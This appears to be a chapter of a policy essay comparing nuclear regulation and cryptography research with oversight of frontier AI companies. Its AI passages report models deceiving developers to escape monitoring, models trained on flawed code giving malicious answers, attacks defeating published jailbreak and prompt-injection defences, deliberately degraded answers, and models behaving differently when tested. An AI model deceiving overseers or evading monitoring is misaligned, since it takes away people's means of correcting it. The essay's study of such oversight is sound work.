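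The agency's own panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, was less helpful. In *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* (1972), a letter to the AEC's chairman, the committee asked that the public receive its advice only in written consensus reports. Such a report would not show which members disagreed, whereas a member of a weapon safety group could attach a minority view.

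The AEC's final rule, issued in December 1973, lowered the maximum permitted temperature of the fuel tubes from 2,300°F to 2,200°F and tightened some other requirements, but it did not close any plants. Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975) records that a federal appeals court upheld the agency's refusal to shut down 20 plants or reduce their power.

The Idaho laboratory had planned to test emergency cooling in a small working reactor in 1971, but poor management, a redesign, stricter quality standards and tight budgets delayed the test until December 1978. The core stayed cooler than the computer models predicted. The critics' worst fears about the cooling systems were probably wrong, but the AEC did not have the evidence to show this during the hearings.

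### From WASH-740 to Three Mile Island

The AEC had also struggled to say how bad an accident could be. In 1957 its Brookhaven laboratory estimated in a report, WASH-740, that the worst accident might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Reactors soon became much larger, and in 1964 the AEC asked Brookhaven for an update. The working papers for the update gave a figure of up to 45,000 possible deaths.

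The AEC told Congress in 1965 that the damage could be greater than the 1957 estimate, but it gave no figures and published no report. Critics obtained the papers in 1973 with the help of the Freedom of Information Act. The AEC had one sound objection to the figure of 45,000, that it came with no probability. Brookhaven had assumed that the safety systems failed and the weather was bad, and nobody could say how likely that was. But the agency could have published the estimate with this warning.

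In 1972 the AEC commissioned Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate the probability of a reactor disaster. His team drew fault trees, diagrams that trace a disaster back through the smaller failures that could combine to cause it, and calculated the chance of each combination. Gruss (1974) reported in *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report* that Kendall's group and the Sierra Club told the AEC that the team's draft seriously underestimated the danger.

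One difficulty is that a single event can cause several failures. Suppose that two pumps each fail once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail once in 10,000 attempts. But if a fire also disables both pumps once in 1,000 attempts, both will fail about 11 times in 10,000. In March 1975, a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to electrical cables while using a lighted candle to look for air leaks. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment.

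Rasmussen's final report, in October 1975, put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. With 100 reactors, the chance of at least one meltdown would be about 1 in 200 each year, or about 14% over 30 years. According to the report, most such accidents would kill few people, and its summary emphasised that nuclear power was much less dangerous than fires, dam failures or air crashes.

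In 1978 an independent review for the new nuclear regulator, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, praised the method but found that Rasmussen had greatly understated the uncertainty. The reviewers could not tell whether his probabilities were too high or too low, and they thought the summary described his report poorly. In January 1979 the regulator withdrew its full endorsement of the summary.

Two months later, on 28 March, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The emergency system started as designed, but the operators misread their instruments and reduced its flow to a trickle. About half of the core melted. The containment held, and very little radioactivity escaped. Studies over the next two decades found no increase in cancer attributable to the accident.

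At the hearings, the AEC and its critics had argued mostly about a large pipe suddenly breaking. Rasmussen had found that smaller leaks and human mistakes were a greater part of the risk, as Three Mile Island also showed. A valve similar to the one at Three Mile Island had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, and the operators there made much the same mistake before correcting it. Neither the regulator nor the manufacturer made sure that operators at other plants learned from it.

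### The reforms after 1974

Congress had ended the AEC's dual mandate before the accident, dividing the agency in two in 1974. The Energy Research and Development Administration, which later became part of the Department of Energy, took over developing nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, with its own research office. President Nixon had asked for the change partly to speed up licensing during the energy crisis, so the split was not simply a victory for the critics. Three Mile Island showed that a regulator with no duty to promote an industry could still miss a warning.

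In the late 1970s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing resident inspectors at plants, and after the Three Mile Island accident it put at least two at each site. They work for the NRC, and the plant's owner must give them the same access as its own employees. In December 1979 the electricity companies set up their own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams of experts, many of them from other companies, to inspect and rate plants.

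| Body | What it can see | What it can compel | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | Company records, test results and incident reports | Repairs, fines and shutdowns | Most of its inspection findings |
| Resident inspectors | The plant and its staff at work, every week | Nothing directly, but they report to the NRC | Their findings, through the NRC |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Plants, staff and the experience of all its members | Nothing by law, but it can press a company through its peers and insurer | Very little |

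The companies had reason to police one another, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against them all. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. The institute had complained about the plant for years without success. After the shutdown, it sent the company's directors a harsh assessment of the management, and the top executives left. The institute insists on confidentiality so that staff will speak frankly to its inspectors. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to keep the institute's reports from the public.

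The evidence on whether the split ended regulatory capture is mixed. The NRC has closed plants, and it withdrew its support for a summary that the industry liked. But it has also changed its rules to help a plant open. After Massachusetts refused to help plan evacuations around the Seabrook plant, just over the border in New Hampshire, the NRC decided in 1988 to assume that states would cooperate in a real emergency, and then licensed the plant. The assumption was reasonable, but it meant that states could no longer block a plant by refusing to plan.

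The strongest evidence of capture comes from the Davis-Besse plant. In 2001 the NRC's staff suspected cracks in the reactor's lid and drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year, but the NRC let it run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole in the lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. The resident inspectors had missed the problem. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had delayed largely to spare the company expense, and that it seemed to demand absolute proof of danger before closing a plant. This was close to the standard Robert Kehoe had proposed for leaded petrol.

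The NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power, so the dual mandate cannot explain its decision on Davis-Besse. But it did depend on the companies it regulated for money. Their fees have paid for most of its budget since the early 1990s, much as drug companies' fees do at the FDA. Davis-Besse is one case, however, and a regulator that never considered costs would close plants for trivial reasons.

### State laws on frontier AI developers

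In AI, the companies themselves hold the dual mandate. The managers of a frontier lab decide how to divide computing power between safety research and the next model, much as Shaw divided his budget between water-cooled reactors and the breeder. Three states have passed laws that require companies to document how they handle the risks. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

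California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. Tamplin's case shows that this protection could be hard to enforce, because his laboratory never dismissed him and could point to real budget cuts when it took away his staff.

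New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also register with the state and publish a safety framework. The state opened registration on 10 November. A week later, the attorney general announced a team to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the maximum fines as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The larger fine is 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company that must register.

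California's law defines a critical incident narrowly. The definition includes loss of control over a model, or theft of its weights, that causes death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this materially increases a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 did not injure anyone, so the companies might not have had to report them under these provisions.

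The public will not see the New York incident reports, because the law exempts them from public-records requests. As with the nuclear industry's institute, confidentiality may encourage companies to be frank. But outside researchers cannot use the reports to check a company's claims, and a state that receives a report may have no way to warn others. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange the reports through a secure system that financial regulators already use. Such a system could provide the kind of prompt warning that other nuclear plants needed after the valve failure at Davis-Besse in 1977.

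New York is also building some expertise of its own. *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026) reports that a new centre at the state university's Binghamton campus will independently assess advanced AI systems and help review the companies' frameworks. The state plans to gather more than 80 researchers there. The centre will use computers from Empire AI, a $500 million research programme that the state runs with private partners, so New York is promoting AI as well as regulating it. But the office that enforces the law is part of the state's financial regulator and does not have to help AI companies grow.

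None of these laws gives a state the AEC's power to refuse a licence. 張 reports that at a New York City Council hearing in October, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google would not promise to automatically hold back a model that had not passed independent safety tests. Besides its licensing power, the AEC owned laboratories that could test the manufacturers' assumptions. It failed to make full use of either, but a state that receives only a company's own documents has much weaker means of oversight.

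Illinois comes closest to requiring an outside check. Its law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. In July 2026, the law firm Morrison Foerster called it the first state law of its kind. An annual audit provides much less oversight than an inspector on site every week, though some AI companies have begun to admit outside evaluators. The audits' value will also depend on whether auditors can run their own tests or only check that a company followed its framework. In 1970, a reactor could satisfy all the AEC's calculations about emergency cooling, but an experiment in Idaho showed that the calculations might be wrong.

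## Cryptography: an independent research field that grew beside the NSA

Daniel Ford and Henry Kendall could question the AEC's engineers about emergency cooling but had no reactor to test, whereas a mathematician who doubts a published cipher can attack it with paper and a computer. In 1970, however, very few people outside government knew how to do this. Most of the experts in Britain and the United States worked in secret for GCHQ or the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercept foreign communications and protect those of their own governments. Within 25 years, researchers in universities and companies were finding faults in the NSA's designs.

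### Public-key cryptography, discovered twice

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to agree on a key. James Ellis of GCHQ suggested in 1970 that this might be unnecessary, and his colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson soon found ways to avoid it. In public-key cryptography, each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and keeps secret a second key that decrypts the message.

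GCHQ did not disclose this discovery to the public until 1997, according to NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*. By then, other researchers were famous for it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford had published the idea in November 1976, and Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT had found a practical method, RSA, the next year.

RSA works because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from their product is very hard. Suppose the primes are 3 and 11. The public key is their product, 33, together with an exponent, 3. To encrypt the number 4, the sender cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient's private key is the exponent 7. Raising 31 to the seventh power and dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. An eavesdropper who factors 33 into 3 and 11 can easily work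 out the private key, but factoring the product of two 100-digit primes was far beyond any computer of the time.

Diffie and Hellman had no access to classified work. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), in Stanford's alumni magazine, reports that the NSA acknowledged this but still regarded their technique as classified. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie later accepted GCHQ's claim to a parallel invention. The agencies had been only a few years ahead, and they lost their lead because outsiders could make the same discovery without their help.

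### The 56-bit key

Independent researchers' first big argument with the NSA was about a cipher for banks and government offices. In 1971 Lloyds Bank asked IBM how to protect the messages that controlled a cash machine, and IBM developed a cipher to do it. Two years later the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), invited proposals for a standard cipher to protect unclassified government data. It received few proposals and chose a version of IBM's cipher, which became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

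The bureau had asked the NSA to judge the proposals, and a declassified internal history by the agency describes the disagreement this caused. A good public cipher might spread to foreign governments and drug traffickers whose messages the NSA wanted to read. But the agency had recently discovered that the Soviet Union was intercepting the telephone calls of American officials and defence companies on a large scale. It decided to help, and then considered whether the cipher could resist every attack except a huge search with very expensive equipment. The NSA tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56.

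A 56-bit key is a string of 56 ones and zeros, so there are 2⁵⁶ possible keys, or about 72 million billion. An attacker who has an encrypted message and knows part of its content can try them one by one. The time needed to try them all is

*time = 2ᵏ ÷ keys tested per second*

where k is the number of bits. Each extra bit doubles the time, so going from 48 bits to 56 multiplies it by 256.

In his *Foreword to Cracking DES* (1998), Diffie recalls that he first guessed a machine that could find a key in a week would cost $650 million. By the time he and Hellman published their estimate in 1977, they had reduced the cost to $20 million and the time to a day. Their machine would have a million chips, each testing a million keys a second.

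| Key length | Diffie and Hellman's proposed machine | The machine built in 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| 48 bits | 5 minutes | 53 minutes |
| 56 bits | 20 hours | 9.5 days |
| 64 bits | 7 months | 6.6 years |

These are the times for trying every key, and the average search would take half as long. The 48-bit key the NSA preferred would have offered almost no protection against such a machine, while IBM's original 64-bit key would have made each search slow and expensive.

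Defenders of the standard disputed the price. *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) records one estimate of at least $72 million for a machine that would not be ready until 1990, and another of about $200 million. Some participants at the workshop, held in 1976, also claimed that the cost would fall tenfold every five years. At that rate, the $200 million machine would cost $200,000 by 1991, so the dispute was mostly about when the key would become too short. The workshop concluded that 56 bits were adequate for business at the time.

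The prediction was slightly too optimistic about the timing. In 1993 Michael Wiener of Bell-Northern Research, a telecommunications laboratory, published a detailed design for a machine that would cost about $1 million and find a key in a few hours. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, built a key-finding machine for less than $250,000. It tested 88 billion keys a second and found the key to a test message in 56 hours, after trying only about a quarter of the possible keys, which was somewhat lucky. Six months later, according to EFF (1999), the machine and volunteers' computers around the world together found another key in less than 23 hours.

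EFF wanted to refute American officials who said that breaking one DES message would take months and computers worth millions of dollars. It published the complete design of its DES-cracking machine in a book so that others could repeat the work. The book appeared only on paper because putting it on the internet might have broken export laws.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had investigated the standard two decades earlier. Its unclassified summary, *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978), reports that most of the scientists the committee consulted expected DES to be secure for at least five to ten years. No one publicly found a key by search for twenty years. But a government that built a key-search machine would have had good reason to keep it secret, and its targets would not have noticed its use.

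The summary also stated that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient. Yet in 1979 the agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, called the accusation that it had tampered with DES to weaken it "totally false". As late as 2011, an NSA mathematician who had helped evaluate the cipher said the agency had wanted it to be as strong as possible, according to Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret*. The agency's own history contradicts this on the length of the key.

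### The substitution tables

Critics also suspected a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that would let the NSA read messages without searching for the key. They looked for it in eight tables called S-boxes. DES encrypts a message in 64-bit blocks, scrambling each in 16 rounds. Every round mixes half the block with 48 bits of the key and passes the result through the tables, which each replace six bits with four. Without the tables, an attacker could find the key by solving simple equations.

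At the 1976 workshop, IBM's designer confirmed that the tables were not random. He said that some of his team's design rules coincided with classified ones and that the team had agreed not to publish them. One participant had analysed the tables and found no weakness, but thought their structure might resemble one that could hide a trapdoor. The designer replied that IBM had spent 17 person-years on analysis and found none, but outsiders could not check his reasons.

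They got their answer after Biham and Shamir (1990), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, described a powerful new attack. The attacker has the target encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. DES mixes in the key with an operation written ⊕, which compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. For any two inputs a and b and any key k,

*(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b*

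If a is 1011, b is 1001 and the key is 0110, mixing gives 1101 and 1111, which differ only in the third bit, as a and b do. So the attacker knows the difference between the two inputs to a table without knowing the key. Each table turns a given input difference into some output differences more often than others, so the attacker can predict a likely chain of differences through the rounds. Pairs of messages that fit the chain reveal parts of the key.

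The attack broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer, and it was faster than trying every key for any version with fewer than the full 16 rounds. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that his team had known about the attack by 1974 and designed the tables to resist it.

One rule was that no output difference could result from more than 8 of the 32 possible pairs with a given input difference, a chance of one in four. Other rules ensured that any chain would involve at least 1.6 tables per round on average. Biham and Shamir later found a way to skip some of the rounds, but their chain still had to hold for 12 rounds, which involve about 19 tables. If the tables' effects are independent, the chance of success for each pair is at most 1 in 4¹⁹, or about 1 in 275 billion.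 In practice, the improved attack was harder than trying every possible key, because it needed the target to encrypt about 160 trillion chosen messages, more than a million gigabytes.

The extent of the NSA's contribution to the tables is less clear. Its history says that it worked with IBM to strengthen them, while the Senate committee found that it had assisted only indirectly and had not tampered with the design. Coppersmith credits the IBM team. None of these accounts supports the idea of a trapdoor.

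IBM kept the design rules secret after discussions with the NSA, because publishing them would have revealed the attack and lost the United States an advantage over other countries. But the secrecy meant that other designers didn't know to protect their ciphers against it. The Japanese telephone company NTT proposed a cipher called FEAL in the 1980s, and academics broke versions of it with the same kind of attack, which IBM had known about for more than a decade.

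The critics had been right about the key but wrong about the tables. The NSA and IBM had asked outsiders to trust them on both without fully explaining why, so outsiders could not tell which assurance to believe until they had caught up with the experts.

### Attempts to restrain publication

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which was about to hold a conference at Cornell University. He warned that publishing papers on cryptography could break arms export law. He gave his home address and did not mention his employer, but reporters soon found out that he worked for the NSA. The Senate committee found that he had acted alone. According to the NSA's history, he had already been promoting the idea inside the agency, which was looking for a way to stop such publication.

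Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer for advice. According to Corrigan-Gibbs, the lawyer thought publication was legal and said the university would defend Hellman if the government prosecuted him, though he could still go to prison if convicted. The lawyer advised against letting two of Hellman's graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, present their own papers, since Stanford might find it harder to pay their legal costs. Hellman presented the papers in October while the students stood beside him, and the government took no action.

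The next year it did act against George Davida of the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, who had applied for a patent on an encryption device. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, reports that the patent office ordered him to keep the invention secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office gave no reasons and no end date. After protests in the press, the government withdrew the order in June 1978.

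The NSA also tried to influence research grants. The National Science Foundation, the main US funder of basic science, let the NSA review proposals on cryptography because nobody else in the government had the expertise. But the foundation kept the final decision and would not accept unexplained objections. The NSA had already seen the proposal that led to RSA and missed its importance, because Rivest had described the work in general terms. In 1980 Inman objected to new proposals from Rivest and Adleman and suggested that they talk to the NSA about funding. Adleman feared that the agency would classify his results. The foundation eventually paid for both projects.

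Inman's staff drafted a bill that would have let a government board restrict publication for up to five years, with prison for anyone who disobeyed. It had no chance in Congress, so he turned to persuasion. He visited Berkeley, and in January 1979 he gave the first public speech by an NSA director, warning that uncontrolled publication could damage national security.

These talks led to a voluntary arrangement in 1981. The NSA invited researchers to send it their papers when they submitted them to a journal, and it could ask for changes or a delay. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA and three by the president's science adviser, but nobody had to comply. Davida was the only member of the planning group to vote against the arrangement, partly because he feared that voluntary review would become compulsory.

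By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It found national security implications in two and settled both cases amicably with the authors. The NSA worried more that a "blockbuster" paper could slip through. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, a law review article, argues that the review system failed and that Congress needed to legislate. The system lasted about ten years and, in Inman's words, "fell apart" as people found more and more uses for cryptography.

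The small number of disputed papers suggests that the review did little harm to the field, though the count leaves out papers that people chose not to write. The Senate committee had warned in 1978 that vague rules alone could discourage research. The export rules lasted much longer than the review. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reports that officials had applied them even to talks at open scientific meetings inside the United States.

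Inman later concluded that his worst fears had not come true, because foreign buyers adopted strong encryption more slowly than he had expected. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that if he faced the decision again, he would ask how quickly researchers could make their systems available to protect American companies.

### Why the field survived

Cryptographers needed little equipment, and they could spread their results by post. After *Scientific American* described RSA in August 1977, MIT received 7,000 requests for the technical report. The draft law would have had to silence people who already understood the method, many of them abroad.

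University posts also protected the researchers. Tamplin's laboratory, which was part of the AEC's network, could take away his staff, but the NSA had no such power over Hellman. His students were more vulnerable, so he spoke for them. Researchers could also take public money without depending on the NSA, because it came from more than one source. The National Science Foundation and the Navy had jointly funded RSA. After RSA was published, however, Inman asked the Navy's research office to let the NSA review similar grants in future. When the NSA started its own programme, Hellman was among the first to apply.

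Inman had at first been puzzled by the academics' interest, since he thought only governments and drug dealers bought encryption. Researchers in California told him that companies would soon need it to protect their computers. They were right, and by the late 1990s a survey cited by EFF had found DES in 466 American and 281 foreign products. Businesses that depended on a cipher had a reason to pay people to look for its faults, and their interests did not always match the NSA's. When the agency proposed a replacement for DES in 1987, the banks objected because they had already spent so much on DES.

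Finally, cryptographers earn great credit for breaking ciphers. Biham and Shamir became famous for an attack on DES that was not practical against the full cipher, and EFF's machine won a $10,000 prize from RSA Laboratories, part of a company that sold rival encryption. A cryptographer who breaks a well-known cipher can expect a prominent paper and perhaps a better job, whereas a medical researcher who repeats a company's trial and gets a disappointing result may struggle to publish it.

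### Clipper and Dual_EC_DRBG

In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with a secret cipher designed by the NSA. The government would hold a copy of each chip's key, and the chip would send data with every call so that police with legal authority could find the right key. ACM (1994), a report for a society of computer scientists, quotes the government describing the plan as a voluntary programme that would improve privacy and also meet the needs of the police.

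In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could forge this extra data by trial and error, because the chip's check on it was too weak. The forger would still have strong encryption, but the police could not find the key. Blaze did not need to know the secret cipher, since he could experiment with the device. Privacy objections and poor sales of Clipper phones probably hurt the plan more than his attack did.

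The NSA's next known intervention was harder to see. Encryption needs random numbers that an attacker cannot predict. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods for generating them. The NSA had supplied one of these methods, Dual_EC_DRBG, as a NIST scientist confirmed in the talk *NIST VCAT Report and Dual EC DRBG* (Kelsey, 2014).

The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve on which points can be added together. Adding a point to itself s times gives sP. This is easy to compute, but working out s from P and sP is extremely hard. The generator keeps a secret number s, and at each step it calculates

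*output = x(sQ), next secret number = x(sP)*

where x means the first coordinate of the point. Now suppose that whoever chose the points knew a number d for which P = dQ. From one output they could recover the point sQ and multiply it by d. Since d × sQ = s × dQ = sP, this gives the next secret number, and with it every later output. The generator leaves 16 bits out of each output, but an attacker only has to try the 65,536 possibilities.

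Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in a short conference talk in August 2007. They did not accuse anyone of knowing d, and no outsider could have proved that anyone did. NIST kept the method in its standard for six more years. In September 2013 *The New York Times*, *ProPublica* and *The Guardian*, using documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, reported that the agency had been undermining encryption standards. NIST then told people to stop using the method, and in April 2014 removed it from the standard, according to Route Fifty (2014).

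Rivest was one of seven outside experts who then reviewed NIST's work. Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* quotes his view that the practical damage might be small, because few people may have used the method, but that the damage to NIST's credibility was considerable. Reuters had reported in December 2013 that the NSA paid the company RSA $10 million to make the method the default in one of its products, so some customers may have used it without choosing to. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

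*NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, drew on the experts' reports. The committee said that NIST could ask for the NSA's advice but had to be able to reject it, and that it needed more cryptographers of its own to do so. The same shortage had made NIST's predecessor turn to the NSA in the 1970s. By 2007, however, independent experts had the knowledge that NIST lacked. They had found the fault and explained the danger in public, but they had no authority to make NIST act on it.

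### Open competitions

NIST had already announced an open competition in 1997 to replace DES with the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Teams from several countries submitted 15 designs and had to publish them in full, with the reasons for their design choices. They then spent two years attacking one another's designs at open conferences. NIST chose a Belgian design, Rijndael, in 2000 and adopted it as the standard the next year. Its shortest keys have 128 bits, and EFF's machine would need about 10²⁰ years to try every key of that length.

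The NSA gave advice during the competition, but NIST did not have to rely on it, because rival teams had the skill and the motive to find faults. An outsider who suspected a trapdoor could read the designers' explanation of every table. The 2014 committee strongly encouraged NIST to use competitions where appropriate.

A large quantum computer could break RSA and similar systems, so in 2016 NIST asked for methods that would resist one. It accepted 69 submissions the next year. In July 2022 it selected four and kept several others under consideration, including SIKE, a system based on relations between elliptic curves. Less than a month later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven, a Belgian university, published an attack that recovered a key for the smallest version of SIKE in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor.

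They found the fault before NIST could adopt SIKE as a standard, whereas NIST removed Dual_EC_DRBG only after a leak. But the ideas behind SIKE had been public since 2011, and the attack used a theorem from 1997 that few cryptographers knew. Many capable people had examined the system and missed the fault. Open competition makes it more likely that someone will find a fault in time, but a system that has survived for ten years may still have one.

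### What outsiders can study in AI

Open-weight models give AI researchers something close to a published cipher, because anyone with a suitable computer can run such a model, inspect its internal computations and retrain it. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained models to write code with hidden security flaws, and found that some then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which customers could retrain through a paid service, and an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Other researchers soon reproduced the effect in open-weight models small enough to run on a laptop.

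OpenAI then looked for the cause in GPT-4o's internal computations. Outsiders had no access to these, so they could study the question only in weaker, open models and had to assume that the answer would carry over to GPT-4o.

AI also has researchers who make their reputations by breaking defences. For *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences that were supposed to stop users or hidden instructions from making a model misbehave. Their attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, though most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. Cryptographers work in much the same way, but few of the people who broke public ciphers worked for the NSA, whereas this team included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as academics.

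The cost of computing is a much greater obstacle in AI than it was in cryptography. In a July 2026 essay, *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, estimates that training a new version of a frontier model costs billions of dollars. That is at least 4,000 times the price of EFF's machine, and training one such model could use up most or all of the federal money for non-defence academic AI research.

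EFF also benefited from waiting. DES kept its 56-bit key for two decades while chips became faster, so a small charity could eventually afford an attack that had seemed to need a government's budget. Outsiders can likewise expect to run models with today's frontier abilities more cheaply in a few years. But the companies will have stronger models by then, and the most important safety questions may be about those models.

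Konwinski wants governments, philanthropists and companies to pay for a shared research centre with frontier-scale computing. He takes the risk of misuse seriously but argues that safety comes from correcting errors, which requires many people to look for them. The history of DES and SIKE supports this argument. He admits that the centre could not match the companies' budgets, so it would only narrow the gap.

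Outsiders also need the companies' permission to use closed models, and they have to trust that they are seeing the real product. Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy under which its model could silently give worse answers to people who seemed to be using it to train competing systems. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers protested. A researcher affected by the policy could have published measurements of a fault the company had introduced on purpose. A DES chip, by contrast, gives the same output for the same message and key no matter who uses it, and anyone can check the result against the published standard.

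Cryptographers also have the advantage of knowing exactly what counts as a break. Participants at the 1976 workshop roughly agreed that a mathematical shortcut would be significant if it revealed 8 to 10 bits of the key. When EFF announced its success in 1998, it could prove the claim by reading out the hidden message. In AI, anyone with access to the same version of a model can check whether a particular instruction makes it give forbidden advice, but researchers have no comparable test for whether a model is deceptive.

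Publishing an attack can also do harm, in both cryptography and AI. Diffie warned in 1998 that every message ever encrypted with DES had become vulnerable, and that people would go on using it for years. Cryptographers usually accept this harm because users can move to a stronger cipher, and because a secret weakness helps whoever already knows it. An AI company can repair a closed model before an attack is published if researchers report the fault privately. It cannot recall an open-weight model from everyone who has downloaded it, so faults are hardest to fix in the models that outsiders can study most freely. And an attack that gets a model to explain how to make a biological weapon might cause damage that repairing the model could not undo.

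Some form of review before publication might therefore be reasonable for a few AI papers. Wallerstein explained in 1982 that the arrangement suited cryptography because the field had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA was competent to judge them. But AI safety is far larger, and even the UK's AI Security Institute could not read every paper closely. The people best qualified to help it mostly work for AI companies or publish in the same field. A reviewer would have to pick out the few dangerous papers in advance, which the NSA failed to do when it read Rivest's proposal for the work that led to RSA.

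## Outside evaluators inside AI companies: access and the right to publish

Outsiders can examine an AI company's unreleased models or internal records only with the company's permission, whereas cryptographers could try to break DES without asking the NSA. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting small teams of outside evaluators. The closest precedent is from 2020, when Meta invited academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US presidential election.

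### The Meta election studies

Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side and chose 15 colleagues. They designed the experiments with Meta's researchers. Meta's staff ran the experiments and handled the raw data, while the academics had the final say over the analysis and the text of the papers. Meta covered the costs of the research but did not pay the academics. It could check papers for breaches of privacy law but promised not to block any because of their findings. The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023.

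The academics had strong publication rights. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who observed the project, judged in *Science* that the work was rigorous and trustworthy, but he did not recommend the project as a model. He described it as "independence by permission", meaning that the academics could report freely on what they found, but only within a project that Meta had agreed to and could shape. They also depended on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed, and someone who has never seen a company's records may not know what to ask for.

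A later dispute about one of the experiments illustrates the problem. For three months around the election, some Facebook users saw posts in chronological order while a comparison group kept the feed ranked by Facebook's algorithm. The change made no measurable difference to political polarisation, which seemed to show that the algorithm was not responsible for it. During the same months, however, Meta's temporary measures against harmful content also changed what the comparison group saw. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued that these measures had reduced the misinformation in people's feeds, so the experiment had not tested the ordinary algorithm.

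In the study's defence, Meta had announced several of the measures in 2020, and the researchers had cautioned that a heated election campaign was an unusual time to run an experiment. But someone who read only the paper would not have known how much the algorithm differed from the normal one. Although the academics controlled what the papers said, Meta could change the product while they were measuring it.

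### The September pledges

AI companies had usually given outside testers much less access than Meta gave its academics. Testers typically got a nearly finished model shortly before its release. OpenAI went a little further with its o3 model. In survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it said that outside assessors had received early checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) as well as the versions it was considering for release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or provide more evidence for them.

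The break-in at Hugging Face clearly showed the weakness of this approach. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. It points out that a model can do harm inside a company long before release, and that the risk also depends on the company's procedures, which testers cannot learn about by questioning the model. A model may also notice that it is being tested and behave differently.

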